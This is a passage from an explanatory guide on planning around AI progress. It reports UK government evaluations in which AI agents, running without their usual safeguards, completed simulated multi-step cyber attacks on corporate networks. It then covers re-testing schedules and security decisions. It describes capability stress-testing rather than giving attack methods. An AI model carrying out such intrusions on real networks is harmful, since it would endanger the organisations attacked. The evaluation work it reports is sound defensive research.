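The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has had successive models attempt the same simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this simulation and a shorter one. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became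 the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The following month, a later version of Mythos Preview completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. The increase from three successes to six could easily be luck (p of about 0.37), but the later version also completed the other simulation, which the earlier one had not. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that capability can jump without a new model release, which is one reason to give register entries a date as well as a trigger.

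AISI also revises its estimate of the pace. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said in December 2025 that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. By February, AISI's estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would multiply by 2.8 at the first rate and by 5.9 at the second. AISI published the new estimate only in May, so until then organisations that relied on the official figure were using one AISI had already replaced.

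The newer estimate did not depend on any one model; it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. AISI set the same limit on how much text each model could process per task, which made the results comparable but understated what the newest models could do. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure its full capability.

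AISI then spent five months building a harder simulated network, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In results published on 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI saying the test was "solved the first time we used it". AISI still underestimated the pace, but regular testing allowed it to find the error quickly.

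Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the NCSC responded by advising organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, including the housing office's, as probably out of date. The NCSC did not claim that AI can break into any well-defended network. In AISI's test, the models ran without their usual safeguards, no human defenders opposed them, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

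Written reviews can follow a similar schedule. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, has added interim updates between its editions, so readers do not have to wait for the next full report to learn that a finding has changed.

AI developers have also written re-test triggers into their safety policies. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten, required a new full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective computing power (which also counts better algorithms) or six months' worth of accumulated improvements to training and use. An ordinary organisation can't measure effective computing power, but it can similarly re-test after a large change or once a set time has passed.

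### What re-testing costs

The office's full test takes two markers about 13 hours and 20 minutes for two systems. Two rounds a year take 27 hours. Testing after every change at the top of the ECI, about seven times a year, would take 93 hours, or more than two and a half weeks of an adviser's time.

Iacono considers a full re-test after every release costly and often unnecessary. He suggests choosing a small set of cases in advance, including difficult ones and ones near the pass mark, and testing a new model on only those. The office might choose four questions that its tool narrowly passed and four that it narrowly failed, which two people could mark in 80 minutes altogether. Eight questions are too few to justify reversing a decision, but a clear change could justify holding the next full round earlier. Nobody has established how well such small sets predict full re-test results.

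An extra full round is worth its cost if

chance of reversing the decision × hours saved per month × months until the next round > hours the test takes

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model would end the drafting ban, that ending it would save 15 hours a month, and that the next round is four months away. The expected gain is 12 hours. That is enough to justify spending 6 hours and 40 minutes testing only the tool that advisers would use, but not enough to justify testing both systems.

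### Better models without better results

A higher test score may not save staff any time. In August 2026 the consultancy McKinsey found that more large firms were scaling up AI agents than a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profit had not risen. That share could stay flat even if profits grew at firms already reporting an effect, and firms that began recently have had little time to benefit. Still, the finding is a good reason not to budget for savings just because a test score has risen.

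Employees may not use the better model. Qi and Wang cite a 2026 report by WalkMe, which sells software to help staff use digital tools. The report found that 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools in the previous month and done the work by hand, and another 33% had not used AI at all. Qi and Wang also cite a 2025 finding that 95% of organisations had seen no return on their generative AI spending. That figure needs an expiry date too, because it describes older systems and firms that were still learning to use them.

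Other companies have planned for more capability than they got. Klarna, a payments company, publicised a chatbot that it said could do the work of hundreds of customer service agents. According to Qi and Wang, it later brought back human workers, saying that it needed to combine the AI's speed with human empathy and quality of service. In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told staff that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. The office therefore bases its staffing plan on timed cases rather than the forecast of 27 passes. If the tool passes 30 questions but the advisers are no faster, the office should recruit.

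### When to wait and when to assume improvement

Adopting an AI tool is usually reversible, but the time spent setting it up may be lost when a better one replaces it. Suppose a tool would take an office 60 hours to set up and save it 6 hours a month, and the office expects to replace it after six months and set up the new one from scratch. The tool would save 36 hours before then, so the office should wait. If set-up took 20 hours, the office should adopt it now. In general, an office should wait if the time a tool would save before being replaced is less than the set-up time that can't be reused.

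The answer depends on a forecast of when the better tool will arrive. If it took a year, the first tool would save 72 hours and be worth setting up after all. A decision to wait therefore also needs an expiry date, or it may last as long as the drafting ban.

Decisions that are hard to reverse require stronger evidence. Suppose that keeping the retiring adviser's post for another six months costs £18,000, and that cutting it too early costs £40,000 in recruitment and delayed cases, after allowing for the salary saved. If p is the chance that AI can already do enough of the work, cutting the post now is better than waiting only if

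p × 18,000 > (1 − p) × 40,000

This requires p to be above 69%. An even chance that AI is ready is not enough.

A successful attack can cost an office much more than unnecessary protection. Better protection that costs £10,000 is worth buying if a successful attack would cost £200,000 and the protection lowers the chance of one by more than 5 percentage points. This can be true even if the office thinks an attack is unlikely.

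It also has to plan for the AI that will exist when the protection is in place. If the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it will have nearly quadrupled by the time a nine-month security project finishes. Attackers may not get the newest models immediately, but that delay is shrinking. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. The NCSC now cites a lag of 4 to 6 months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. A nine-month project that starts in December 2026 could therefore finish too late, so the office should begin with measures that take days, such as installing overdue updates and taking systems that don't need internet access offline.

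If AI progress slows, little of this work will be wasted. The NCSC's annual review covered 337 incidents and found that most successful attacks still exploited familiar weaknesses, so the same measures help against human attackers.

The office should assume improvement only in AI that could harm it. If it relies on an AI tool to catch mistakes in letters, it should assume that the tool is no better than its last test showed. The same forecast can therefore support different dates for different decisions. In the earlier example, the 80% range for when AI could complete eight-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate was about seven to 30 months. An organisation worried about attacks that need this capability should be ready within seven months, while one that hopes to save staff time with it should have a budget that still works if the capability takes 30 months to arrive.
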